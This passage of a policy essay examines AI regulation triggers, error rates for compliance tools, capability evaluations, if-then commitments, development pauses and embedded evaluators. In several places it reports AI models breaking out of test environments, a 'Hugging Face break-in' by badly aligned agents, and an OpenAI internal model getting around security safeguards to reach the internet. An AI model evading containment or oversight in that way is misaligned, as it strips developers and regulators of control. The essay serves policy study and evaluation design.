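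But the price cap could weaken that incentive. If 1,000 models a year needed checking, toolmakers could together earn at most $10 million a year from the checks, and validating a tool that tests for dangerous biology capabilities might cost more than that. Government funding would then matter a great deal.

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that the trigger should fire in time because an AI system too weak to automate compliance is probably also too weak to be very dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. The argument is plausible for the ability to run a test, but more capable AI does not by itself ensure that the test gives the right answers.

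### What the 1% limits would mean

O'Keefe and Frazier do not work through the error rates in their clause. The two calculations below are not theirs.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models and the bill covers 10 of them. A tool that misses 1% of covered models and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will, on average, correctly flag 9.9 models and wrongly flag another 9.9. Half of its roughly 20 flags will therefore be wrong. The share of wrong flags depends heavily on how rare covered models are.

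| Models truly covered, out of 1,000 | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | about 10 | 91% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 8% |

If 10 of every 1,000 models are covered, a tool would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% for 99 of every 100 flags to be right. Legislators who read "a false positive rate not exceeding 1%" might think it already promises that accuracy.

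False alarms are manageable if experts review the flagged models, and the clause makes that review easier by requiring a readable summary. In the podcast, O'Keefe uses a made-up figure of $1 million for the cost of a full evaluation today. At that price, screening 1,000 models for $10,000 each and having experts evaluate the 20 flagged ones would cost $30 million, compared with $1 billion for evaluating all of them by hand. Charging a small firm $1 million because of a false alarm would be unfair, but a subsidy could fix that.

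Misses are harder to correct, because nobody reviews a model that the tool has cleared. Even at a miss rate of 1%, the tool has nearly a 10% chance of clearing at least one of the 10 dangerous models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies.

The second calculation concerns how the Secretary of Commerce could know that the miss rate is below 1%. The obvious way is to run the tool on models already known to be dangerous. If the tool's true miss rate is 1%, its chance of catching n dangerous models in a row is 0.99^n. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is lower than that, the Secretary needs a run long enough that a tool with a 1% miss rate would manage it at most 5% of the time:

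0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

The tool must therefore catch about 300 known dangerous models without a miss. If it misses one, it must be tested on 473 models with no other misses. Even a tool with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half what the law allows, would have only a 22% chance of catching all of the first 299.

The bill is most needed when the first model with the dangerous ability appears, but only one such model would exist then, and the Secretary would need about 298 more. Slightly modified copies of that model would not make up the difference, because a tool that recognises one of them will probably recognise the rest.

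It is also hard to show that a model belongs on the list. The bill's definition depends on how much the model helps a person, so the most direct evidence would be an experiment with people. Suppose 10% of participants succeed using only the internet and 15% succeed with the model's help, a relative increase of 50%. An experiment would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers could not responsibly use a real pathogen, so they would have to use a harmless substitute and argue that the results carry over.

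If the clause requires this kind of proof, the evaluation lag must be positive, because dangerous models have to exist before anyone can show that the tool detects them.

### Ways around the shortage

Evaluators could test the tool on proxy models, which would be a few hundred varied models trained to be good at a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, such as working with a safe microbe. This would catch many of the tool's faults before any dangerous model existed. It would not establish a 1% miss rate for the real danger, since the tool might do worse on models that acquired the ability in some other way. Training the proxies on the dangerous task itself would give better evidence, but it would mean making hundreds of dangerous models.

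Legislators could instead accept a higher miss rate, which would need far fewer examples.

| Highest miss rate allowed | Dangerous models the tool must catch without a miss | Chance that at least one of 10 dangerous models gets through at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10% |
| 5% | 59 | 40% |
| 10% | 29 | 65% |
| 20% | 14 | 89% |

Even 14 is a lot when the first dangerous model has just appeared. A looser limit would make more sense for harms that people can notice and fix than for engineered pathogens.

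A lawyer might answer that the sample clause leaves the decision to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion" and does not require 95% confidence, so the Secretary could rely on expert opinion and tests with proxies. This would let the law start much earlier. But the 1% limit would then rest on an expert's estimate rather than a measurement, and part of the appeal of waiting was that the test would already have been shown to work.

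The problem is much smaller for other duties. If a law requires a transparency report, evaluators can compare thousands of automated reports with good human ones without waiting for a dangerous model. An automatability trigger therefore seems well suited to paperwork and routine checks. For rare and catastrophic capabilities, it would need a much weaker standard of proof or a date after which the law applies anyway.

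### Too late, stalled or misused

O'Keefe and Frazier concede that their trigger could take effect too late if a dangerous capability arrives before the software that automates compliance. They say the trigger's merits depend on whether policymakers worry more about regulating too early or too late. In the podcast, O'Keefe says the trigger makes most sense for problems where no catastrophe is likely to happen before the tools are ready.

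They also admit that their sample clause doesn't force the Secretary to make a decision. An administration that disliked the law could simply never declare a tool good enough. They say legislators could add a provision to prevent this.

Rozenshtein, who hosts the podcast and teaches law at the University of Minnesota, asks why the law should wait for tools at all. California has often told car makers to cut emissions by a certain date before the technology to do so existed. Frazier accepts that the trigger favours delay, but thinks AI is close to automating many compliance tasks, so the wait would be short. He also suggests a fallback date, so the law would take effect after, say, 18 months or three years even if nobody had built the tool. This would answer much of the objection, since a company that expected to pay for manual evaluations from a known date would want a cheaper tool before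 then.

Without such a date, AI companies might prefer that the tools never appear. O'Keefe replies that antitrust law would probably forbid the companies from agreeing not to build them, and that an outside firm could build one on an open model.

O'Keefe and Frazier point out in a footnote that a malicious actor could also use the tool as a reward signal. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that it scores higher. A tool that accurately detects the ability to help engineer pathogens could supply those scores, and someone could keep training a model until it passed the threshold. The clause increases this risk by demanding a cheap tool that every affected firm can use. The risk would be lower if toolmakers had to verify their customers and report only whether the bill covers a model.

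An honest company could misuse the tool in the opposite direction, by adjusting a model until the flag disappears while the ability remains. Rozenshtein raises this as an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Frazier is less worried, because the software would only do background work and firms would get no reward for a particular result. The lack of reward is hard to reconcile with the paper, which suggests substantial ones. Firms using approved tools might face fewer inspections or even gain protection from negligence suits, and under the sample bill a favourable result would also let a company export its model. The paper does say that firms that manipulate the tool should lose the protection.

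### Europe's Digital Omnibus

The EU recently considered a trigger of this general kind for high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric systems. The AI Act's rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and companies were expecting technical standards that would explain how to comply, but the standards were late. According to the Council of the EU, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to adopt them. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the rules were due to apply.

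The standards bodies tried to catch up by letting a draft that did well in public consultation skip the final vote, leaving any comments to be dealt with in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Companies would get a standard sooner but might have to adjust to a revised one soon afterwards.

In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to link the start of the rules to the availability of support for complying with them. The Commission would decide when enough standards, specifications or guidelines existed. The rules would then apply six months later to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 12 months later to AI built into regulated products. If the Commission had not decided in time, the rules would apply anyway, from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and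 from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The proposal had the kind of fallback date that Frazier suggested two months later. Its condition was much easier to meet than the one in O'Keefe and Frazier's sample clause, because it set no error rate or price and the Commission could have helped satisfy it by publishing its own guidelines.

Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the reactions. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, supported the link and said its members needed standards and guidance before the rules applied. Telecommunications groups wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, preferred fixed dates, and the consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the delay itself. The Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between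 €68 million and €204 million, but did not carry out a separate impact assessment.

The European Parliament chose fixed dates for "predictability and legal certainty", according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its press release on the vote. The Council agreed, and the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dropped the condition. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old start date.

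The new dates are the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so dropping the condition removed the possibility that the rules would start earlier. If the Commission had declared the support measures ready on 1 January 2027, for example, the Annex III rules would have applied from 1 July instead of 2 December. Businesses got certainty and the longest wait the proposal allowed, which probably suited most of them.

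This is better evidence about the politics of triggers than about their safety. The condition depended on whether guidance was ready, and many of the systems it covered were already in use, so nobody was waiting for a capability to appear. The EU also did not apply this approach to the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers already had to evaluate them without a formal European standard.

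CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the first delayed standard in July. That standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, so it provides no test of what a model can do. As of June 2026, a cybersecurity standard was still a draft, with publication planned for January 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft on how AI systems should keep logs, was planned for publication on 30 May 2027. If the Commission had waited for that standard and declared everything ready the same day, the Annex III rules would have started on 30 November 2027, two days before the date now fixed in law. If the standards are delayed again, the rules will start without them unless the EU postpones the rules once more.

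## The case for building tests before the capability arrives

A tool that has to catch hundreds of dangerous models before anyone can rely on it will arrive after those models. People who want tests earlier accept weaker proof that the tests work in order to have them sooner. They want evaluators to work out in advance what a dangerous ability involves, write tasks that require it, and start testing while every model still fails them.

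O'Keefe and Frazier also want companies to start building tools now. The disagreement is about whether anyone should act on the result of a test that has never detected a dangerous model.

### Anticipatory governance

Much of the literature on preparing for a technology before its effects appear is about nanotechnology. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". He places it between going ahead regardless and banning the technology, where the options include licences, liability rules, standards and testing.

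Guston distinguishes anticipation from prediction. He wants people to be ready for several plausible futures, and in a 2008 article, quoted in *Anticipatory Governance in Practice*, he describes the aim as "building the capacity to respond to unpredicted and unpredictable risks". The technology assessment movement of the late 1960s, by contrast, had hoped to predict where technology was going. *Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, a book chapter on this history, quotes Harvey Brooks, who wrote in 1976 that a technology assessment should ideally forecast the full range of possible consequences, at least as probabilities.

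Developers can build a test suite without knowing when an ability will arrive, but they need a fairly specific idea of what that ability is. Similarly, a town can stock sandbags without knowing the year of the next flood, but it has to know that the danger is water. The philosopher Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, describes the usual demand for anticipatory governance as a demand for preparedness "based on knowledge of what may come". That description fits test suites better than Guston's own wording does.

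Guston divides the capacity into foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means working out several plausible futures for people to discuss. His centre at Arizona State University held a workshop with a laboratory developing a device to detect disease before symptoms appear, and the researchers changed the focus of their work as a result. Someone designing a test suite would similarly write down several ways a model could cause serious harm, then look for skills that many of these scenarios require. A task that tests one of these skills stays useful even if most of the scenarios turn out to be wrong.

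Engagement means involving the public. In 2008 the centre ran a forum in six places across the US, where ordinary citizens deliberated about using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. For a test suite, public input matters most in deciding how much harm counts as severe and how many false alarms to tolerate, because engineers have no special authority on either question. People who run hospitals or water plants may also know which attacks they could recover from within an hour.

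Integration means that natural and social scientists work side by side. Guston (2011) writes in his lecture slides, *Anticipatory Governance*, that "Scientists know things we don't, and vice versa". Test designers would need to see unreleased models and work alongside the people who train them, because an evaluator who first sees a model on launch day can't give much warning about it.

Guston argues that the three have to develop together. His evidence is encouraging but limited. It mostly shows that researchers changed what they thought about or worked on, not that anyone averted a harm. He also had plenty of time. In 2010 he could still write that most nanotechnology products on sale showed little sign of the field's revolutionary potential. Even so, money was short, and it is hard to protect a budget for a problem that nobody can see yet. His centre had planned for about $13 million but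 received $6.2 million, and environmental health and safety was among the themes it dropped.

### Early warning for AI

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made a similar argument about AI in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. The group included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities throughout a model's development, including during training, to get early warning of them. Developers would use the results to decide whether to continue training, whether to release the model and how well to guard it.

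"Model evaluation for extreme risks" suggests treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or the model itself pursued harmful ends. Evaluators can therefore raise an alarm after testing a model's abilities, without first establishing what it tends to do. The paper also warns that evaluators would miss dangers they hadn't thought of, and that people might trust the tests too much.

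Much of this has since become company policy. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of this industry group has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The frameworks set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one gets more scrutiny, stronger safeguards or both.

### How evaluators develop such a test

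In the water plant example, the fear is that a model will become able to take over the control software without human help. Evaluators begin with a threat model, a description of who would cause the harm, how, and how bad it would be. They might settle on criminals with little hacking skill who direct a model to attack a utility and leave thousands of people without safe water for days. This already determines part of the test. The model must do nearly all the work itself, and the test excludes attacks that need an accomplice inside the plant.

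They then look for bottleneck skills, which these criminals lack today and can't succeed without. Getting from the office computers to the separate network that runs the pumps may well be one, while writing a convincing email is not. People who defend such networks can tell evaluators which steps defeat most attackers. If a model can't do one indispensable step, the attack fails however good the model is at the rest, so evaluators can learn a lot from testing that step alone. They could be wrong that a step is indispensable, though, if there is a way around it.

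Evaluators can't run the test on a real water plant, so they write proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes that require the same skills. Here they might build an imitation of a utility's network, cut off from the internet. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a benchmark of this general kind from the testing lab Irregular. It measures, among other things, whether a model can run its own code on a remote machine, gain more privileges on that machine and reach a restricted network.

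A proxy may still be a poor guide to the real capability. David Slater, who co-founded the AI red-teaming company Armadin, told Axios that evaluators are "very far away from measuring" whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. He wants tests to cover longer attacks, count the effort and cost involved, and run on systems that resemble real ones. He also reports that models are getting better at trying to break out of test environments. Realistic tests therefore need strong containment, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

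Next, evaluators give the tasks to people. If experienced professionals complete 70% of them and novices 10%, a model's score of 40% becomes much easier to interpret. Evaluators can see whether skilled hackers pass where novices fail, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can check a test before a capable model exists. They can also give a weak model the answer to one step at a time, to find out which steps hold it back.

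The check has limits. A model may have memorized thousands of published software flaws and still fail at something a novice finds easy, so a score that separates people by ability might not do the same for models. There is also no human baseline for an ability that no person has, such as coordinating thousands of copies of oneself.

Finally, evaluators choose an alarm level, the score at which the developer has to respond. It should be lower than the score at which the capability becomes dangerous, and the margin between the two is the safety buffer. The buffer has to allow for how much models will improve before safeguards are ready, for abilities that evaluators failed to draw out, and for chance:

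alarm level = danger level − expected improvement − missed ability − measurement error

In an invented example, the danger level is 70%, the score professionals get. Models gain 4 points a month, the developer tests every three months, and safeguards take two months to prepare, so a model could gain 20 points over the five months before safeguards are ready. Better prompting and software might add 8 points, and with 100 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score by 10. The alarm level is then 70 − 20 − 8 − 10 = 32%, which leaves a buffer of 38 points. With only 25 tasks, the measurement error would be about 20 points, which would lower the alarm level to 22%.

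A model that scores 35% would set off this alarm even though it probably couldn't take over the plant. The alarm is meant to go off early, so that the developer has time to run more realistic tests and strengthen its safeguards. But the calculation assumes steady progress. If the next model gains 40 points at once, the developer gets no warning, so this approach depends heavily on accurate capability forecasts.

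### Why start before anyone has seen the capability

The argument begins with irreversible harms. A developer can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad tax advice and compensate the people who followed it, but nobody can recall a released pathogen. When people can repair the damage cheaply, waiting and learning from it often makes sense.

Tests also take time to build. Evaluators have to consult specialists, write and debug tasks, and recruit people for the baseline. If they start only after someone has noticed the capability, the tests will lag behind it, and in the meantime developers may release a dangerous model without knowing it is dangerous.

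None of this shows that any particular test is worth building early. For that, the test has to work, someone has to act on the result, and the harm averted has to be worth more than the cost. A simple rule puts these together. Build early if

p × h × L × q > c

where

- p is the chance that the capability arrives before a late test would
- h is the harm per month while no test exists
- L is the number of months without a test
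- q is the share of that harm an early test would avert
- c is the cost of the early test.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that p is 5%, h is $10 million, L is 9, q is 0.5 and c is $2 million. The expected benefit is 0.05 × $10 million × 9 × 0.5 = $2.25 million, so the early test is barely worth its $2 million cost. If q is only 0.25, the benefit falls to about $1.1 million and waiting is better.

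The result is sensitive to q, and q is easy to overestimate. The test has to detect the capability, the developer or a regulator has to respond, and the response has to prevent the harm. If each step has an 80% chance of success, q is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. So even q = 0.5 requires each step to be fairly reliable. The strongest argument for waiting is that a test based on a wrong guess about the capability has a q close to zero.

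The same harm figure can describe very different situations. An average of $10 million a month might mean steady fraud, or a 1% monthly chance of a $1 billion disaster. If h were $1 billion a month, the early test would be worth its cost once p exceeded about 1 in 2,250. Almost any imaginable catastrophe would meet that threshold, so for extreme harms the rule is more useful for ranking possible tests than for approving individual ones.

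Nobody knows p precisely either. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that defence planners prepare for scenarios that are plausible, serious and demanding, even while they disagree about how likely those scenarios are. This is a good reason to start work on some tests without an agreed forecast, although a planner still needs a rough sense of likelihood to choose which tests to build.

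The cost is somewhat easier to estimate, but c should include only the extra cost of building the test early. If evaluators would have to build it eventually, that extra cost comes mostly from spending the money sooner and from any work they have to redo once they see a real model. The benefit may also go to someone other than whoever pays. A developer that spends $2 million to spare the public $2.25 million of harm loses money unless it would have been liable for that harm. This is one argument for public funding.

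### Wasted tests and false alarms

With p at 5%, an early test has a 95% chance of being unnecessary, because a late one would have been ready in time. A programme of early tests may still pay off, even though critics can fairly call most of the tests wasted. Twenty tests like the one above would cost $40 million, and on average one of the capabilities would arrive early and its test would avert $45 million of harm. If the twenty are independent, there is a 36% chance that none of the capabilities arrives early and the whole $40 million looks like a mistake. A legislature that judges the programme after a few quiet years could easily cancel it.

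Evaluators can reduce the waste by reusing the expensive parts. For example, they could adapt an imitation network built for a water plant to represent a hospital. Sarma and colleagues do not expect any one benchmark to be definitive. They recommend continuing support for organisations that keep developing new assessments and hold some test questions back. That support fits Guston's idea of a capacity better than a finished test suite does. A team that has already built several suites can probably build another quickly, even for a danger it did not foresee.

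The safety buffer causes some of the false alarms, because a wider buffer gives more warning but also catches more harmless models. The rule can account for false alarms by including their expected cost in c. If there is a 10% chance that the test wrongly delays a product at a cost of $5 million, that adds $0.5 million to c, for a total of $2.5 million. This is more than the $2.25 million benefit, so the early test is no longer worth building.

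The usual way to limit the harm from false alarms is to attach a mild consequence to the first alarm. A developer whose model scores above the alarm level might have to bring in expert red-teamers, and only their findings could delay the release. An early test used this way doesn't need the 1% error rates that O'Keefe and Frazier would require of a tool whose result is final. Too many false alarms will still do damage, because engineers who have investigated nine may not look carefully at the next alarm.

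### What governments are building

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tasks for testing self-replication, is a good example of a test that came early. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published it in April 2025. It divides the ability into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a company's servers, installing the copies elsewhere and keeping them running. The suite has 86 tasks in 20 groups.

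The researchers judged that none of the five models they tested posed a credible threat of replicating itself. If they were right, and if the tasks capture the skills that matter, the evaluation lag for self-replication was negative, meaning the tests came before the capability. The suite also came out three months before the EU's final Code of Practice listed the capability, which weakens the claim by Prandi and colleagues that no established methods existed. The lead may have been short, though. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task groups when given ten attempts at each task, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions.

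In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has concentrated on getting access to models before release. It had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that these developers may hand over models with some or all safeguards removed. That helps evaluators measure capability, because they learn little about whether a model can do a task if it refuses. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has also announced a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026).

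The most ambitious US effort is a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency until 1 August to develop it. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold to become "covered frontier models". The order rules out a compulsory licence, but under a separate voluntary framework, due on the same day, developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

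For some cyber capabilities this was already late. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 9 July, says that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. So officials had acted against one model more than three weeks before the benchmark was due. The process could still be early for later capabilities. The Service also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

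The voluntary framework seems to have been ready on time, or nearly. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it met the deadline, and an official said the same in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). On 4 August the White House went over it with invited companies, the only ones who would see it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Forlini (2026) called it a "current draft" in Fortune that day. Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but that the thresholds and the list of covered models remained secret.

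It is unclear whether the agencies also finished the benchmark by 1 August. In late August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA was taking a key role in the testing programme. The advocacy group Protect Democracy then sued for the records and received 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He doesn't say whether a benchmark score played any part. The reported rejections also make the testing sound much less voluntary than the order's text does.

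Keeping a test of this kind secret prevents developers from training models to pass it and attackers from learning from its tasks. But outsiders can't check whether the tasks resemble real attacks or whether the safety buffer is wide enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, act as independent assessors. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. Independent assessment would take some extra time but seems well worth it, since an error in a secret test could otherwise go unnoticed for years.

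At least one early warning in 2026 seems to have come from the developers. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies believed they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, though they had not done so. The NSA published a warning and guidance for companies, and the administration asked the developers to pause the work.

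## The case for holding back development until adequate tests exist

Starting early does not guarantee that a test will be ready in time. Some people therefore want a general rule based on requests like the US administration's to pause work on cryptography. Under this rule, developers would wait to build models that might have a dangerous ability until someone can test for it.

Holding back development until adequate tests exist reverses the burden in O'Keefe and Frazier's automatability trigger. A missing tool delays the model instead of the rule, so the developer loses money until somebody builds the tool. Developers also have the unreleased models and much of the expertise that toolmakers need, so it makes some sense to put the pressure on them.

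Delaying development shortens the evaluation lag because the capability arrives later. In the water plant example, the test came six months after the ability, so training the model six weeks later would have cut the lag to about four and a half months. Removing the lag entirely would require a delay that lasts until the test works.

How long a halt lasts depends on what counts as an adequate test. If a law required proof that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, supplying that proof would take about 300 such models. The halt would stop anyone from building them, so it would never end. People who want a temporary halt therefore have to accept weaker evidence, such as results from proxy tasks with a wide safety buffer.

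### If-then commitments

The safety frameworks that frontier developers publish contain a conditional version of this idea, often called an if-then commitment. The developer names a capability threshold, tests new models for it, and promises what it will do if a model reaches it, such as strengthening safeguards, postponing a release or halting training.

Such a promise is hard to apply when the test results are unclear. Suppose the threshold is giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and evaluators have 50 tasks that experts consider necessary steps. A model that fails most of them is probably below the threshold, but one that completes all 50 may be above it or may lack a practical skill the tasks don't cover. METR had a similar problem when it could not establish an upper limit on one model's ability.

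When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could no longer rule this out, so it applied stricter safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, while saying that it had no definitive evidence of this. Both companies responded to inconclusive tests by adding safeguards and releasing their models.

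Their written policies differed more. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before release at its "High" level, and during development only at the more dangerous "Critical" level. It also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to include an unconditional promise to halt if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. The February 2026 version dropped that promise and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Both companies had therefore made a halt depend partly on their competitors.

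Anthropic has since slowed down anyway. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in the autumn that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. On 30 November it announced it would postpone pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. It wants the time to protect the model's weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then.

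Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, improve. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future ones.

The release pause comes closest to what advocates of holding back want, because it ends when something works rather than after a fixed period, as the 14-day wait does. Two weeks may be enough to run an existing test suite, but it is hardly enough to build a new one.

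### Amodei's proposal

The announcement followed an argument that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wants companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. They would still train models, but they would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

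He gives two reasons for doing this now. First, he writes that progress has been much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. Second, he points to the Hugging Face break-in. He fears that within six to twelve months, AI agents as badly aligned as those involved, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so there was little to study. He believes an extra year or two would be far more useful today.

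This is a good argument for slowing down, but it counts against stopping too early, because evaluators also learn from models that can do part of a dangerous task. If developers had stopped in 2023, today's tests of autonomous hacking would probably be worse.

The plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
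- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei calls this step the key to verifying any promise to slow down. The second step requires other companies and, for some kinds of coordination, government support.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026) summarises them in *AI*, a newsletter for investors. Companies at or near the frontier would assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days, rather than Anthropic's current 14, before using a much more capable model to improve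 the next one. Finally, capability thresholds would block training or deployment of any model without matching gains in safety and security.

The last principle would turn an if-then commitment into law, and the second would give someone other than the developer the power to enforce it. Both depend on good tests, because without them an agency can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards have kept pace.

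Amodei still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because he wants AI's benefits and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

### Who supported it

Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the plan. Parekh says that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft did too, but that Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented and Washington called the plan a hoax. Anthropic and other companies still later signed a White House accord in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

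Supporting evaluators is easier for a company than supporting a slowdown, because it can host evaluators and still train its next model on schedule. OpenAI has gone somewhat further. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

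### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Embedded evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them observing models during training, following decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talking directly to employees. In Amodei's plan, they would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both its training processes and its finished models.

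Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator inside the company has a chance to notice an ability around the time it first appears, while one who sees only the finished model may not find it until months later.

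Anthropic began in October with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Anthropic can redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

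On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

### Standards, people and independence

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei has an "extremely naive" view of what the job involves. There is no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't check work that none of its members understands. By that measure, six people can cover only a small part of a frontier company.

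He also worries about evaluators' independence. Evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks may find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects commercial and political considerations to influence what companies redact, and Chiodo thinks reserving the right to redact at all defeats the purpose.

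Financial incentives add to the problem. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told CalMatters that evaluators have admitted they are careful about what they say because they want companies to invite them back.

Some of this can be fixed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks companies to use several evaluation organisations, give them full editorial control and never make payment depend on what they find. It also asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the company. Accenture may find that last condition difficult to meet because it helps businesses deploy AI. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building evaluation capacity, which would ease the staff shortage but could also tie the two firms together.

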